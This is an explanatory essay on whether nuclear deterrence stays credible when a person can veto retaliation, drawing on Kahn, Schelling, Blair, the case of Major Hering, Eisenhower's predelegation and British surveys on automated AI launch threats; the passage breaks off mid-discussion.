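# Whether nuclear deterrence can safely include a human failsafe that the enemy knows about

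## Why retaliation must be believed, and what a human failsafe is

A human failsafe is any point in a nuclear launch system at which a person can prevent a launch. Nuclear-armed states have reason to want one because warning sensors sometimes report attacks that are not happening. But a failsafe may also slightly weaken nuclear deterrence, which is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The threat works only if the enemy expects retaliation, and an enemy who knows that a person can stop it may expect it less.

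Suppose satellites report several hundred incoming missiles. A computer has accepted the report and will fire the country's own missiles in ten minutes unless the officer on duty cancels the launch. If the report is false and he cancels, he prevents a nuclear war. (The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who judged a satellite warning to be false in 1983, is the usual example of such a judgement.) But if the report is true, cancelling leaves the attack unanswered. He might cancel because he doubts the sensors, or because he believes them but sees no point in killing millions of people for a country that is about to be destroyed. The attacker's planners could have considered this before launching, and if they decided that he would probably cancel, his presence made the attack more attractive.

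### Deterrence and belief

Deterrence gave governments a reason to own weapons they openly acknowledged were destructive: they needed them, as Weiner (2023) puts the reasoning, to ensure that nobody would ever use them. This logic rests on a change in how states can hurt each other. Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army to do as it liked with the enemy's cities. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, points out that nuclear weapons remove this step, so a state can punish an enemy it has not defeated, and the enemy can punish it back.

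A first strike is an attack that aims to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can fire. A state has a first-strike capability if such an attack would leave the victim unable to retaliate, and a second-strike capability if it can absorb a first strike and still launch a devastating attack in return. When both sides have a second-strike capability, strategists call the condition mutually assured destruction, or MAD. Slantchev argues that MAD makes crises safer. If neither side can escape retaliation by striking first, neither has to fear that the other is about to strike, so neither has a reason to preempt it. When forces are vulnerable, each side's fear of a first strike gives it a reason to strike first.

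Bruce Blair, who served as a Minuteman missile launch officer before he became a scholar of nuclear command, thought this picture of the Cold War was false. *Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014), his review of Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, draws on declassified studies which concluded that a small number of Soviet warheads could kill the American leadership and cut the links to its forces. The missiles would survive, but nobody would be able to order their launch. The Soviet side was similarly vulnerable, and Blair thought both governments therefore leaned towards striking first. This dispute is about the facts of the period and doesn't undermine the logic of deterrence. Blair and Slantchev agree that retaliation deters only if it can happen, and Blair adds that this requires the people and radios to survive along with the weapons.

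Leaders who threaten nuclear retaliation must be willing as well as able to carry it out. A threat is credible to the degree that an opponent believes the threatener will follow through, and nuclear retaliation is hard to make credible because of what theorists call a commitment problem. Before an attack, the threat is worth making because it may prevent the attack. Once the warheads have landed, the threat has failed. Carrying it out would not bring back the dead, but it would kill millions of civilians on the other side and might draw further strikes from any weapons the enemy held in reserve. A leader who considered only the consequences from then on might well decline to retaliate. An attacker can work this out beforehand, and so may not believe the threat even if the leader sincerely means it.

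Leaders may retaliate anyway, from anger or duty, or to destroy the enemy's remaining missiles. Armed forces have tried to make retaliation more certain by preparing the people who would carry it out. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) recalls instructors telling trainees that their willingness to turn their launch keys was crucial to deterrence. The trainees signed documents professing that willingness without reservation, and a typical launch officer then went through hundreds of mock launches. The signed pledge shows that the Air Force counted the crews' state of mind as part of the deterrent, though it could not compel anyone to turn a key.

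### From warning to launch

The American system is the best documented, and it shows roughly where a person can step in during a launch. The times below come from Blair's reconstruction of a Russian attack with land-based missiles, which take about half an hour to arrive. Missiles from submarines near the coast could take half as long.

| Minutes after enemy launch | What happens | What a person can do |
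|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rockets | Nothing yet |
| By 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | Judge the warning false |
| 4–10 | Officers reach the president and brief him on the threat and his options | Advise him to wait |
| 10–17 | Ground radars pick up the missiles; the president deliberates | Decide not to launch, or not yet |
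| 17–20 | The president gives an order; the Pentagon checks his identity and transmits it | Question the order, or refuse it as illegal |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles | Refuse to act |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos | Nothing: nobody can recall them |

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides the early part of the process into surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. Sensors record an event, analysts combine the records with intelligence and confirm by voice with the sensor sites that the data are valid, and a commander judges how likely it is that an attack is under way. The aim is to have data from two sources that depend on different physics, typically infrared satellites and radar. This is sensible, but the radar data arrive only about ten minutes after the missiles are launched.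 Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, notes that a president under time pressure may order a launch before then. Launch on warning means launching on the basis of sensor reports, before any warhead has exploded.

In Blair's timeline, the president has roughly six minutes to decide, and the Congressional Research Service cites estimates of less than ten. He is free to do nothing and wait for the missiles to land. The submarines do not require such a quick decision, because in that timeline their missiles leave 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first enemy warheads have already exploded. Even so, General Lee Butler, who once commanded the strategic forces, described a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack".

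Once the president gives the order, individual refusal matters much less. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the president. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, though the Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. Lower in the chain of command, the system is designed to work even if some officers refuse. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of fifty Minuteman missiles, and Knight-Boyle reports that the votes of two crews are enough to launch all fifty, so the six officers in the other three crews could refuse without stopping the launch. On a submarine, by contrast, a launch reportedly needs the participation of four particular officers.

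These people have more room to question an order when the president starts the conversation. Peter Feaver, a political scientist, distinguishes cases in which the military wakes the president from cases in which the president wakes the military. If a president called the command centre unprompted and asked for a nuclear strike, there would be no deadline. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command (the headquarters that runs the US nuclear forces), told Knight-Boyle that the officers should then say they need more information and convene advisers. There is no time for that when missiles are in the air. So people in the American system can already resist an unprovoked launch more than they can resist retaliation. A false alarm is the hard case because it looks like a real attack to the people inside the system.

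### Locks, launch authority and overrides

People who reassure the public that "a human is in control" of nuclear weapons can mean different things, and the differences matter for deterrence.

Negative control is a safeguard that prevents launch without a valid order. The standard example is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the right code. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes a related device inside the warhead, a switch that opens only on a unique signal. The weapon cannot store this signal, so a person has to enter it. These devices stop thieves, accidents and rogue officers, but not an ordered retaliation, because the codes come with the order.

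Human launch authority is the rule that a person, not a machine, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In the United States, under a Department of Defense directive, only the president can authorize their use. The rule does not determine what the president will decide, so an enemy who believes he is vengeful has as much to fear from him as from an automatic system, perhaps more.

An override, or veto, is a person's power to stop a retaliation that someone has ordered or a machine has triggered. The imaginary officer at the start of this section has one, and the same Minuteman squadrons provide a small real example. Blair wrote in 2014 that a single crew can vote to launch on its own. A timer then runs for at least thirty minutes, and when it expires all fifty missiles fire unless another surviving crew has vetoed the vote. (This fits Knight-Boyle's account if two votes launch the missiles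 promptly and one vote launches them late.) If an attack has killed the other four crews, nobody can veto and the launch goes ahead. An officer who merely refuses to vote therefore does not stop a launch that another crew has voted for.

A little notation shows why the override is the awkward one. Let $r$ be the chance that the means of retaliation, including the people and communications needed to order it, survive a first strike. Let $v$ be the chance that a person then vetoes retaliation after a real attack. The chance that the attacker suffers retaliation is

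$$r(1-v).$$

If $r$ is 90%, the attacker faces a 90% chance of retaliation when $v$ is zero and a 72% chance when $v$ is 20%. A leader who never gives the order counts toward $v$ just as an officer who cancels it does, because the attacker escapes retaliation either way. A coded lock does not count toward $v$, and neither does human launch authority unless the enemy expects the person who holds it to refuse.

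Locks and launch authority can still lower $r$ indirectly. A locked missile is useless if the code never arrives, and a president who has been killed cannot order a launch. Submarine crews kept some technical ability to launch after losing contact with their commanders until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting coded control devices to its submarine missiles. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan left senior commanders conditional authority to launch in case the president was killed (Kennedy did so by keeping Eisenhower's instructions in force). The Soviet Union relied on Perimeter, its "dead hand" system, to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. These are problems of survival and communication, and engineers can work on them without asking what anyone would choose to do.

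American planners keep the two matters apart. They estimate the chance that a weapon reaches its target by multiplying its chance of surviving an enemy strike, its mechanical reliability and its chance of getting through enemy defences. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 Strategic Command instruction that also requires a separate measure, the probability that crews will receive a valid order "and perform all necessary actions to commit a nuclear weapon when directed". Strategic Command uses this number to identify deficiencies and trends, but does not include it in the multiplication. Hayes complains that the overall chance of a weapon arriving when the president wants it to is therefore unknown. The measure also starts when the order is transmitted, so it excludes the chance that the president never gives one. It comes from tests and exercises, which are better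 evidence of whether crews can follow the procedure than of what they would do with their own cities burning. The main calculation amounts to an estimate of part of $r$ with $v$ set to zero.

### Always and never

The Department of Defense requires that a nuclear weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it, and never detonate in any other circumstances. Insiders call this the "always/never rule". War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, credits the name "always/never dilemma" to Feaver, who studied civilian control over the American arsenal in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992).

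Part of the "never" half is ordinary engineering with numerical limits. Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident, before the enabling signals arrive, it must not exceed one in a million. The "always" half is harder to quantify because it depends on people. The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which the political scientist Scott Sagan writes that political authorities wanted a military organization that would "always be able and willing" to destroy its targets at a moment's notice, a demand he thought was impossible to meet.

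It is a dilemma because measures that help with one half tend to worsen the other. Giving generals conditional launch authority made retaliation more likely after the president's death, but it also meant more people could start a war without him. Safeguards against unwanted launches can make retaliation less certain. Slantchev, who rates the danger of accidental war as slight, remarks that the American system has so many fail-safe devices that one might be forgiven for doubting whether it could retaliate at all.

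An override is meant to serve the "never" half. It helps by raising $w$, the chance that a person stops a launch on a false alarm, and does harm by raising $v$, the chance that a person stops real retaliation. Whether a state can safely have one depends partly on whether $w$ can be high while $v$ stays low, given that the same officer has to make both judgements from the same kind of evidence in the same few minutes. It also depends on what the enemy believes about the failsafe, because an attacker acts on his own estimate of $v$, which may be badly wrong. An override that no officer would ever use to stop real retaliation still weakens deterrence if the enemy thinks that one would.

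## How a known override lowers the expected cost of attacking

The imaginary officer doesn't decide whether to cancel until an attack has begun, and an attacker can take advantage of this. We can see how by using what game theorists call backward induction, which means starting with the last decision and working back to the first.

Suppose the officer knows the attack is real. For the reasons given in the last section, retaliation would then only add to the dead, unless it destroyed the enemy's reserve weapons before they were launched. So a humane officer who considers only what he can still change will cancel the retaliation. The attacker decides before the officer does and can foresee this. Since the attacker expects no reply, he only has to ask whether an unpunished attack would leave him better off than peace.

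Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the American research institute RAND, saw that a president could reason the same way. In a 1960 passage included in *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a compendium of his work, he wrote that a president whose anger subsides for long enough will realize he cannot undo the damage, and revenge may then make less sense to him than making the best of a bad situation.

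Taken literally, the argument defeats nuclear deterrence even without an override, because the president who must order the retaliation is in the same position as the officer who can cancel it. But that result depends on the attacker being certain what kind of person he faces, which puts $v$, the chance of a veto, at 1. A real planner would be less certain. He might think that one officer in five would cancel, without knowing which officer would be on duty, which would put $v$ at 20%. The question is then how high $v$ can go before an attack becomes worthwhile.

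### How much doubt deterrence can bear

Let $G$ be what the attacker gains from an attack that goes unanswered, compared with staying at peace, and let $L$ be what he loses if the other side retaliates in full. The chance of retaliation is $r(1-v)$, as before, so the attack is worth

$$G - r(1-v)L.$$

The threat deters him if this is negative, that is, if $r(1-v)L$ exceeds $G$. Solving for $v$ gives

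$$v < 1 - \frac{G}{rL}.$$

The right-hand side is the highest chance of a veto at which deterrence still works. The values below are illustrative, use arbitrary units, and are not estimates for any real country.

| Illustrative case | G | L | r | Expected loss with no veto (rL) | Limit on v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain, secure forces | 10 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 900 | about 0.99 |
| Large gain, secure forces | 300 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 900 | about 0.67 |
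| Small gain, vulnerable forces | 10 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 | 0.80 |

If the gain is small and the victim's forces are secure, which is roughly the situation under MAD, the attacker would have to be about 99% sure of a veto before he attacked. Even a known 50% chance of a veto would not change his decision. If the gain is 300, he needs only about a two-thirds chance. If the victim's forces are vulnerable, the threshold falls to 80% even for a small gain, because the chance of retaliation without a veto is only one in twenty.

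All these limits are far above 20%, but the limit falls quickly as $G$ approaches $rL$. Suppose the gain from attacking the vulnerable state rises from 10 to 45. Without an override, the expected loss is 50, and the attacker stays at peace. With a 20% chance of a veto, the expected loss is 40, and he attacks. Against secure forces, the same 20% would change his decision only if the gain were between 720 and 900. So a small known chance of a veto matters little under secure MAD, but it can matter a lot when the stakes are high or the forces are vulnerable.

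The gain from attacking can rise even if victory would bring nothing new. Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, set out a similar comparison in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) and pointed out that peace can become less attractive. A government may be losing a limited war, losing its allies, or facing an uprising at home. If it expects to fall anyway, an attack that would have looked absurd a year earlier may look like its best chance.

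Ellsberg also thought planners should consider how much better waiting is than striking, not just whether it is better. American estimates of Soviet values might be wrong, those values might change, or a Soviet subordinate might act without authority. He expected a wider gap between waiting and striking to reduce each of these dangers. By this measure, an override weakens deterrence even when $v$ stays below the limit. A 20% chance of a veto narrows the gap from 890 to 710 in the case of small gain and secure forces, and from 40 to 30 when the forces are vulnerable.

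Among other strong simplifications, the inequality treats the attacker as risk-neutral, meaning that a 1% chance of losing 1,000 troubles him exactly as much as a certain loss of 10. Kahn doubted that nations behave like this. He wrote that although the certainty of a small punishment might deter a criminal better, a small risk of utter destruction might deter a nation better. If so, deterrence can work at a higher $v$ than the formula gives. Weiner mentions contrary evidence in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people tend to take very risky gambles to avoid losses, so a government that thinks it is already losing may attack at odds that a more comfortable one would refuse.

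The formula also assumes that the attacker knows all four values. Satellites can help him estimate $r$ by counting missile silos, but $v$ depends on what strangers would do in a situation that nobody has ever been in. The formula covers one decision to attack, one veto, and retaliation that comes either in full or not at all. Additional vetoes would change the result considerably. If ten people could each stop the retaliation, and each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of them would stop it. Finally, the formula gives peace a value of zero, so it leaves out the attacker's fear that the other side will launch first, perhaps by mistake.

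### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

If doubt about a person weakens the threat, a state could remove the person. Kahn explored the extreme version of this idea in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He wrote that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable, and then imagined a device that had some of these features to perfection.

*Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014), a magazine reprint of the passage, describes how the machine would work. For perhaps $10 billion, the United States would build a device whose only function was to destroy all human life, and might bury it thousands of feet underground. A computer would monitor hundreds of sensors around the country and set off the device if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over American territory. The Soviet premier would know that ordering an attack meant killing himself and his whole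 population. Kahn thought that, leaving aside coding errors, the machine would seem to be the "ideal" deterrent of a direct attack. In the inequality, $r$ is close to 1, $v$ is zero, and $L$ is nearly as large as it could be.

A deterrent cannot be both fully inexorable and fully controllable. If nobody can stop a doomsday machine, an attacker has no hope of a reprieve, but nobody can stop it when a sensor fails or five bombs go off by accident either. The machine gave deterrence the best possible chance of working, but Kahn called it "not sufficiently controllable". If deterrence failed anyway, he argued, the machine would kill too many people "too automatically".

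He was not satisfied with putting leaders in charge of the machine either, because a few individuals would then hold the power of life and death over the entire world. He doubted that any government would spend billions to give them that power. He thought most decision-makers would rather accommodate the enemy to the point of surrender, or live with a large risk of surprise attack.

Kahn meant the Doomsday Machine as a caricature. Around 1960 many people assumed that any nuclear war would be instant, total and unstoppable, and he wanted to show what such a war would look like if someone engineered it. He also described a less extreme Homicide Pact Machine, under which an attack would automatically destroy both countries but not everyone else. This is much closer to what a real automatic retaliation system would do. Kahn thought the Homicide Pact Machine had many of the same drawbacks, and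 was dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

Kahn also reported how people chose between two imperfect systems. One was invulnerable to attack but carried a 1% risk of accidental war. The other was safe from accidents, but a clever attacker could defeat it. Wohlstetter records that most people preferred the second. They were willing to accept less certain retaliation to avoid an accidental war, which is the same trade-off that an override involves.

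### Why a threat need not be certain

The economist Thomas Schelling gave a more technical reason to stop short of Kahn's Doomsday Machine. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960), he treated a commitment as a way of moving first. A defender who visibly binds himself to retaliate has no choice left to make after the attack, so an attacker who reasons by backward induction cannot count on him to show mercy. The Doomsday Machine is such a commitment. Schelling then asked whether a commitment has to be complete.

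In his model, an opponent who defies a threat gains 1 if the threatener does not carry it out and loses $X$ if he does. The threat works if the chance that he carries it out is greater than $1/(1+X)$. An attacker who suffers retaliation still keeps his gain, so $X$ equals $L/G - 1$ and the required chance is $G/L$. This is the same condition as before, with $r(1-v)$ as the chance of retaliation. If the loss is 1,000, that chance must exceed 1% when the gain is 10 and 30% when the gain is 300.

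Making the threat more certain than this costs nothing as long as the threat works. But it might fail, for instance because the opponent never understood it or had already committed himself to attack. Let $P$ be the chance of such a failure, and let $Y$ be what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat, on a scale where success is worth 1. If $\pi$ is the chance that he carries it out, then the threat is worth

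$$1 - P - P\pi Y.$$

This gets smaller as $\pi$ rises, so the threatener does best with the smallest $\pi$ that still deters. If $P$ is 1% and $Y$ is 1,000, again for illustration, a threat of certain retaliation is worth about minus 9, which is worse than making no threat. A threat with a 5% chance of retaliation is worth about plus 0.5, and 5% is more than enough to deter an opponent who needs only 1%.

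Schelling also considered threats that go off by accident, like a watchdog that bites people who are not trespassing. If a dog that is more likely to bite intruders is also more likely to bite innocent visitors, the owner has another reason not to want it too fierce. A human failsafe with a high $w$ and a low $v$ would break that link.

By this reasoning, a state with a 90% chance of retaliating against an enemy whom 1% would deter can accept a lower chance for the sake of safety. Going all the way down to 1% would be reckless, because Schelling's result assumes that all deterrable opponents have the same values. He noted that if opponents vary, as burglars presumably do, the chance of deterring one picked at random rises with the chance of punishment. A state that doesn't know its enemy's $G$ should therefore keep its chance of retaliating well above the minimum.

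Schelling's best-known idea, "the threat that leaves something to chance", came from a different problem. Joshua Pollack explains in Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017) that American strategists around 1960 were preoccupied with West Berlin, which NATO could not defend with ordinary forces. A threat to launch a deliberate nuclear attack on the Soviet Union to save the city was hard to believe, because carrying it out would have been suicidal. Schelling's answer was that the United States could instead credibly warn that a fight over Berlin might get out of hand through accident, third parties or "imperfection in the machinery of decision". Even the side making such a threat can't be sure whether it will end up in a nuclear war. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling remarks that we can sometimes "get a little credit for not having everything quite under control".

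This answers the backward induction argument, because an attacker who counts on a calm last decision may never get one. But it is an awkward defence of the human failsafe. The chance in Schelling's threat comes from imperfect control, and a failsafe is meant to improve control. A failsafe that reliably stopped every launch the leadership did not want would leave less to chance, so a threat like the one over Berlin would deter somewhat less.

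Slantchev thinks the risks are so hard to quantify that it is probably impossible to use the strategy with any precision. Weiner goes further, arguing that accounts of the Cold War overstate how much control leaders had and that luck also affected the outcome. If she is right, a government cannot set the chance of retaliation at a precise figure such as 5%, so it cannot choose an optimal level. The argument that deterrence does not require certain retaliation still holds.

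McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later made a simpler version of the argument, which he called "existential deterrence". He thought that large, survivable arsenals deter mainly by existing, because nobody can be sure what would happen if a nuclear war began, and that declared policies and elaborate strategies add little. Kahn had made a similar argument in 1960, writing that even an enemy who is reasonably certain that the United States would not rationally use its weapons must have "some qualms", because the United States might use them accidentally, irresponsibly or in desperation.

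Existential deterrence is a strong reply if a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attacker, since it is hard to imagine him being 99% sure that nobody would fire back. It is a weaker reply if deterring him takes at least a 30% chance. A vague fear of retaliation may not lead him to estimate the chance that high, particularly if his enemy has announced that an officer can cancel the launch and the attacker has some reason to think the officer would.

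### Anger, duty and drill

The backward induction also oversimplifies the people involved. Pollack thinks it isn't very hard to convince an enemy that a nuclear attack will bring nuclear retaliation, provided that the weapons survive, because "vengeance alone is a powerful motivator". He thinks it is harder to make that threat convincing for lesser attacks, such as an invasion of an ally. Kahn's remark about the president supports this, because it applies only after the president's anger has abated. A president with six minutes to decide may still be furious when the time runs out. But no bomb will have exploded on his territory by then, and he might hold back because he doubts the warning. A submarine captain who receives his orders later has more evidence and more to avenge, but also more time to cool down.

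Nobody has ever had to make this decision, so there is little evidence about it. Blair told Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017) that he would expect presidents to vary a lot, depending on their character and temperament. Some thoughtful people say they would refuse. Ron Rosenbaum, in Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), recalls that the Israeli military ethicist Moshe Halbertal told him no nuclear retaliation was morally acceptable. Rosenbaum came to agree, and ended a book by urging anyone with a launch key not to turn it under any circumstances. It seems safe to say that $v$ is above zero and well below 1, but not much more.

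Armed forces rely on training rather than temperament to ensure that missile crews will launch. Crews repeat the launch procedure so often that turning the key becomes routine. *Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016) describes two to three months of training at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where trainees studied the Minuteman missile and its emergency war orders, then practised in a replica launch control centre. They trained for another one or two months at their own base before going on duty. Blair, who went through this training, told Radiolab that the Air Force conditioned the crews "almost like a Pavlovian dog".

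The design of the system makes individual doubts matter less still. As the last section explained, the votes of two Minuteman crews out of five are enough for a prompt launch. If each crew had an independent 20% chance of refusing, the chance that fewer than two would vote to launch is about 0.7%. (The crews' doubts might not be independent, of course. A rumour that the warning was false could reach all of them.)

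The case of Major Harold Hering suggests that the Air Force would accept little doubt from its launch officers. In 1973 Hering, an experienced rescue pilot who had served in Vietnam, was training at Vandenberg to become a missile launch officer. He was satisfied with the safeguards that kept crews from launching on their own, but when a class turned to pre-emptive strikes, he noticed that nobody had explained what checks there were on the president. He asked the instructor, who told him to put the question in writing. Hering wrote that he might one day have to launch because of an "invalid, unlawful order", and asked how he could know he was taking part in a justifiable act. By his account, the Air Force pulled him from training about six days before graduation. His superiors told him he had no need to know.

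Rosenbaum reproduces a *New York Times* headline from the period reporting that an Air Force panel had recommended discharging a major who challenged the "failsafe" system. The major, Hering, lost his security clearance and a promotion, appealed for two years, and had to retire, after which he became a truck driver.

Whether he would have turned the key is in dispute. His letter said that he would, though with "a conflict of conscience". The head of Strategic Air Command wrote that Hering had attached a personal condition to every such assurance, such as that he thought the order legal or was convinced of its moral necessity. When Radiolab read this statement to him more than forty years later, Hering flatly denied having said any of it. (He had also told Rosenbaum a few years earlier that he agreed nobody should turn a launch key, so his views may have moved over the decades.)

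Hering was worried about a president starting a war, not about retaliation. In principle, an officer could doubt an unprovoked order and still be entirely reliable after an attack. But a crew in an underground capsule receives a valid order without proof of the reason for it. If officers apply their own conditions to one kind of order, they are likely to apply them to the other. Sonya McMullen, a former missile officer, agreed when Radiolab suggested that there can be no doubt about whether a crew will obey. The Air Force therefore had grounds to remove an officer who asked for reasons, and the press coverage may even have helped deterrence by showing the Soviet Union that doubters were removed. But this also made the crews less useful as a check on a reckless president.

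### Delegation and automation

Advance delegation, the conditional launch authority that American presidents gave senior commanders during the Cold War, mainly raises $r$. It can also lower $v$ by passing the decision to an officer who already has instructions.

*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) presents the best-documented example. President Eisenhower gave a few top commanders authority to respond to a major attack if they had no time or no way to consult higher authorities. The authority lasted only until they could reach the president or his successor. Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording so that nobody could assume this authority "through accident or misinformation".

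Commanders' authority depended on the type of attack. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains the release of government records, they could fire nuclear weapons at incoming bombers without asking anyone. If Soviet forces attacked American troops overseas, commanders who could not reach the president could strike those forces, but not Soviet territory. If Soviet strategic forces attacked the United States and nobody could reach the president, the head of Strategic Air Command had instructions to order an attack on the Soviet Union. A partly censored order in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* covers the case in which the Joint Chiefs are out of contact and a nuclear attack "has in fact occurred", a condition that a report from the sensors would not have met.

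Delegation was flawed as a commitment, though, because Eisenhower kept it secret. He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that allied governments would learn of them and try to restrict American weapons or expel American forces. During the 1964 election campaign, President Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record. Published references to the instructions appeared only in the early 1980s. In 1998 the Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said that some elements of the arrangement still existed.

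Delegation that the enemy doesn't know about makes retaliation more likely without making it more believable. The Soviet Union may have guessed that the United States had delegated authority, but the United States gave it no reason to. Slantchev's account of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 describes the same problem on the Soviet side. American officials didn't know that Soviet commanders in Cuba were able to fire nuclear missiles, so the commanders' authority did not deter them from going ahead with plans to invade. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, knew about the authority and knew that the Americans didn't. This frightened the Soviet government, and Slantchev thinks it is why Khrushchev had to back down.

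Automation goes further, because it leaves nobody with a decision to make after the attack. If the machine really has no override, $v$ is zero, since neither pity nor the pointlessness of revenge can stop the launch. But an enemy can't inspect the computer to confirm this, and he knows that its owners have strong reasons to keep a hidden switch, since they would be the first to suffer from a false alarm. Researchers have used surveys to test whether people find an automatic threat more believable. Whatever the effect on belief, having no switch also makes $w$ zero, so the machine launches even when the sensors are wrong.

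## Experiments on whether removing the human makes a threat more believable

Nobody can watch a real attacker weigh up an automatic nuclear threat, so researchers have asked people to imagine facing one. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, report three surveys, two of the British public and one of Members of Parliament (MPs). The two political scientists expected automation to make a nuclear threat more believable because a computer doesn't care whether carrying it out would be suicidal, unless somebody programs it to. (They think automating nuclear launch would be extremely dangerous, but wanted to know whether a government might be tempted to do it.)

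### The Estonian scenario

The scenario is set in 2030. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Respondents first read an ambiguous threat that did not mention nuclear weapons. In it, Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia and said that Russian radars and satellites could detect such attacks.

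Respondents then read a version in which Russia explicitly threatened to immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft. Half read that Putin would make the final decision, while the other half read that Russian AI systems would launch automatically when they detected a NATO attack, with a computer making the final decision. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated version, they also confirmed that the system was on.

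Schwartz and Horowitz measured credibility by asking respondents for the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line. They also asked whether respondents supported crossing it, and how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO held back. The table shows how the answers changed when the threat was automated.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
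|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Told that a computer makes the final decision | Yes | No | No |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant change |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant change | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of mistaken nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change |

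### What the public believed

In the 2023 survey, automation made the threat more believable and more effective. When a computer controlled the weapons, 20% of respondents strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% when Putin controlled them. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this support to Britain's treaty commitment and to some respondents' suspicion that Putin was bluffing.

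They had also expected automation to make respondents see Russia as more threatening, which would make them more willing to spend money on defence and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. Automation had no significant effect on any of these. They suggest that any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed opinion about as far as it would go.

The increase in the perceived risk of a mistake complicates the result. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that this added risk might help the side making the threat, because a frightened opponent may back down. But a threat gives its target a reason to obey only if obeying makes punishment less likely. If automation adds about 12 percentage points to the chance of nuclear use when NATO crosses the line, and about 13 when it doesn't, then NATO gains no more from obeying than it did before. Backing down could still make sense if it would end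 the crisis and persuade Russia to switch the system off. Some respondents may have reasoned this way, and others may just have been more afraid.

In the February 2024 survey, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence about the computer making the final decision, partly because a real system might well include an override. They also removed the matching sentence about Putin, and expected the two changes to make the threats seem more alike. The effect on credibility remained. The effect on support for crossing the line was in the same direction as before but no longer statistically significant.

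In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later article for a general audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report a credibility effect of over 13 points among more than 1,000 British citizens. They don't say which survey this comes from, but the figure is larger than the 12.3 points from 2023, so it may come from 2024. If it does, removing the sentence didn't make the automated threat any less believable.

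Respondents in 2024 still read that Russia's response would be completely automated, so this result doesn't show that a possible override is irrelevant. The description only left out a statement that the computer has the last word. Nobody told them that a person could stop the response, and many may never have considered the possibility.

### The puzzle of the MPs

The polling company YouGov put the 2024 wording to 117 MPs. Each MP read both explicit threats, in random order, because comparing answers from the same person makes better use of a small sample. On average, they put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% when Putin controlled the weapons and 39.1% when a computer did, a difference that was not statistically significant.

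The small sample probably doesn't explain the result. The average estimate was 34.3% after the ambiguous threat and about four points higher after the explicit one, a statistically significant difference. The survey would therefore very probably have detected a 12-point difference like the one in the first public survey. Putin's mention of nuclear weapons mattered more to these MPs than his giving a machine control of them.

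The figure of 39.1% is also surprisingly low. The MPs had read that a machine would launch if it detected NATO crossing the line, and that two intelligence services had confirmed it was on. Someone who took this at face value would put the chance of a launch close to 100%, with some allowance for technical failure. The MPs may have doubted the intelligence, expected the sensors to miss the attack, or assumed that Putin had secretly kept a way to stop the launch. If they assumed the last of these, officially removing the human had not convinced them that no one could intervene.

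Yet the MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, a net change of ten or eleven people in a sample of 117. On the full seven-point scale of support and opposition, the average response changed by only 0.18 points. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for why an automated threat would deter MPs more when they found it no more believable.

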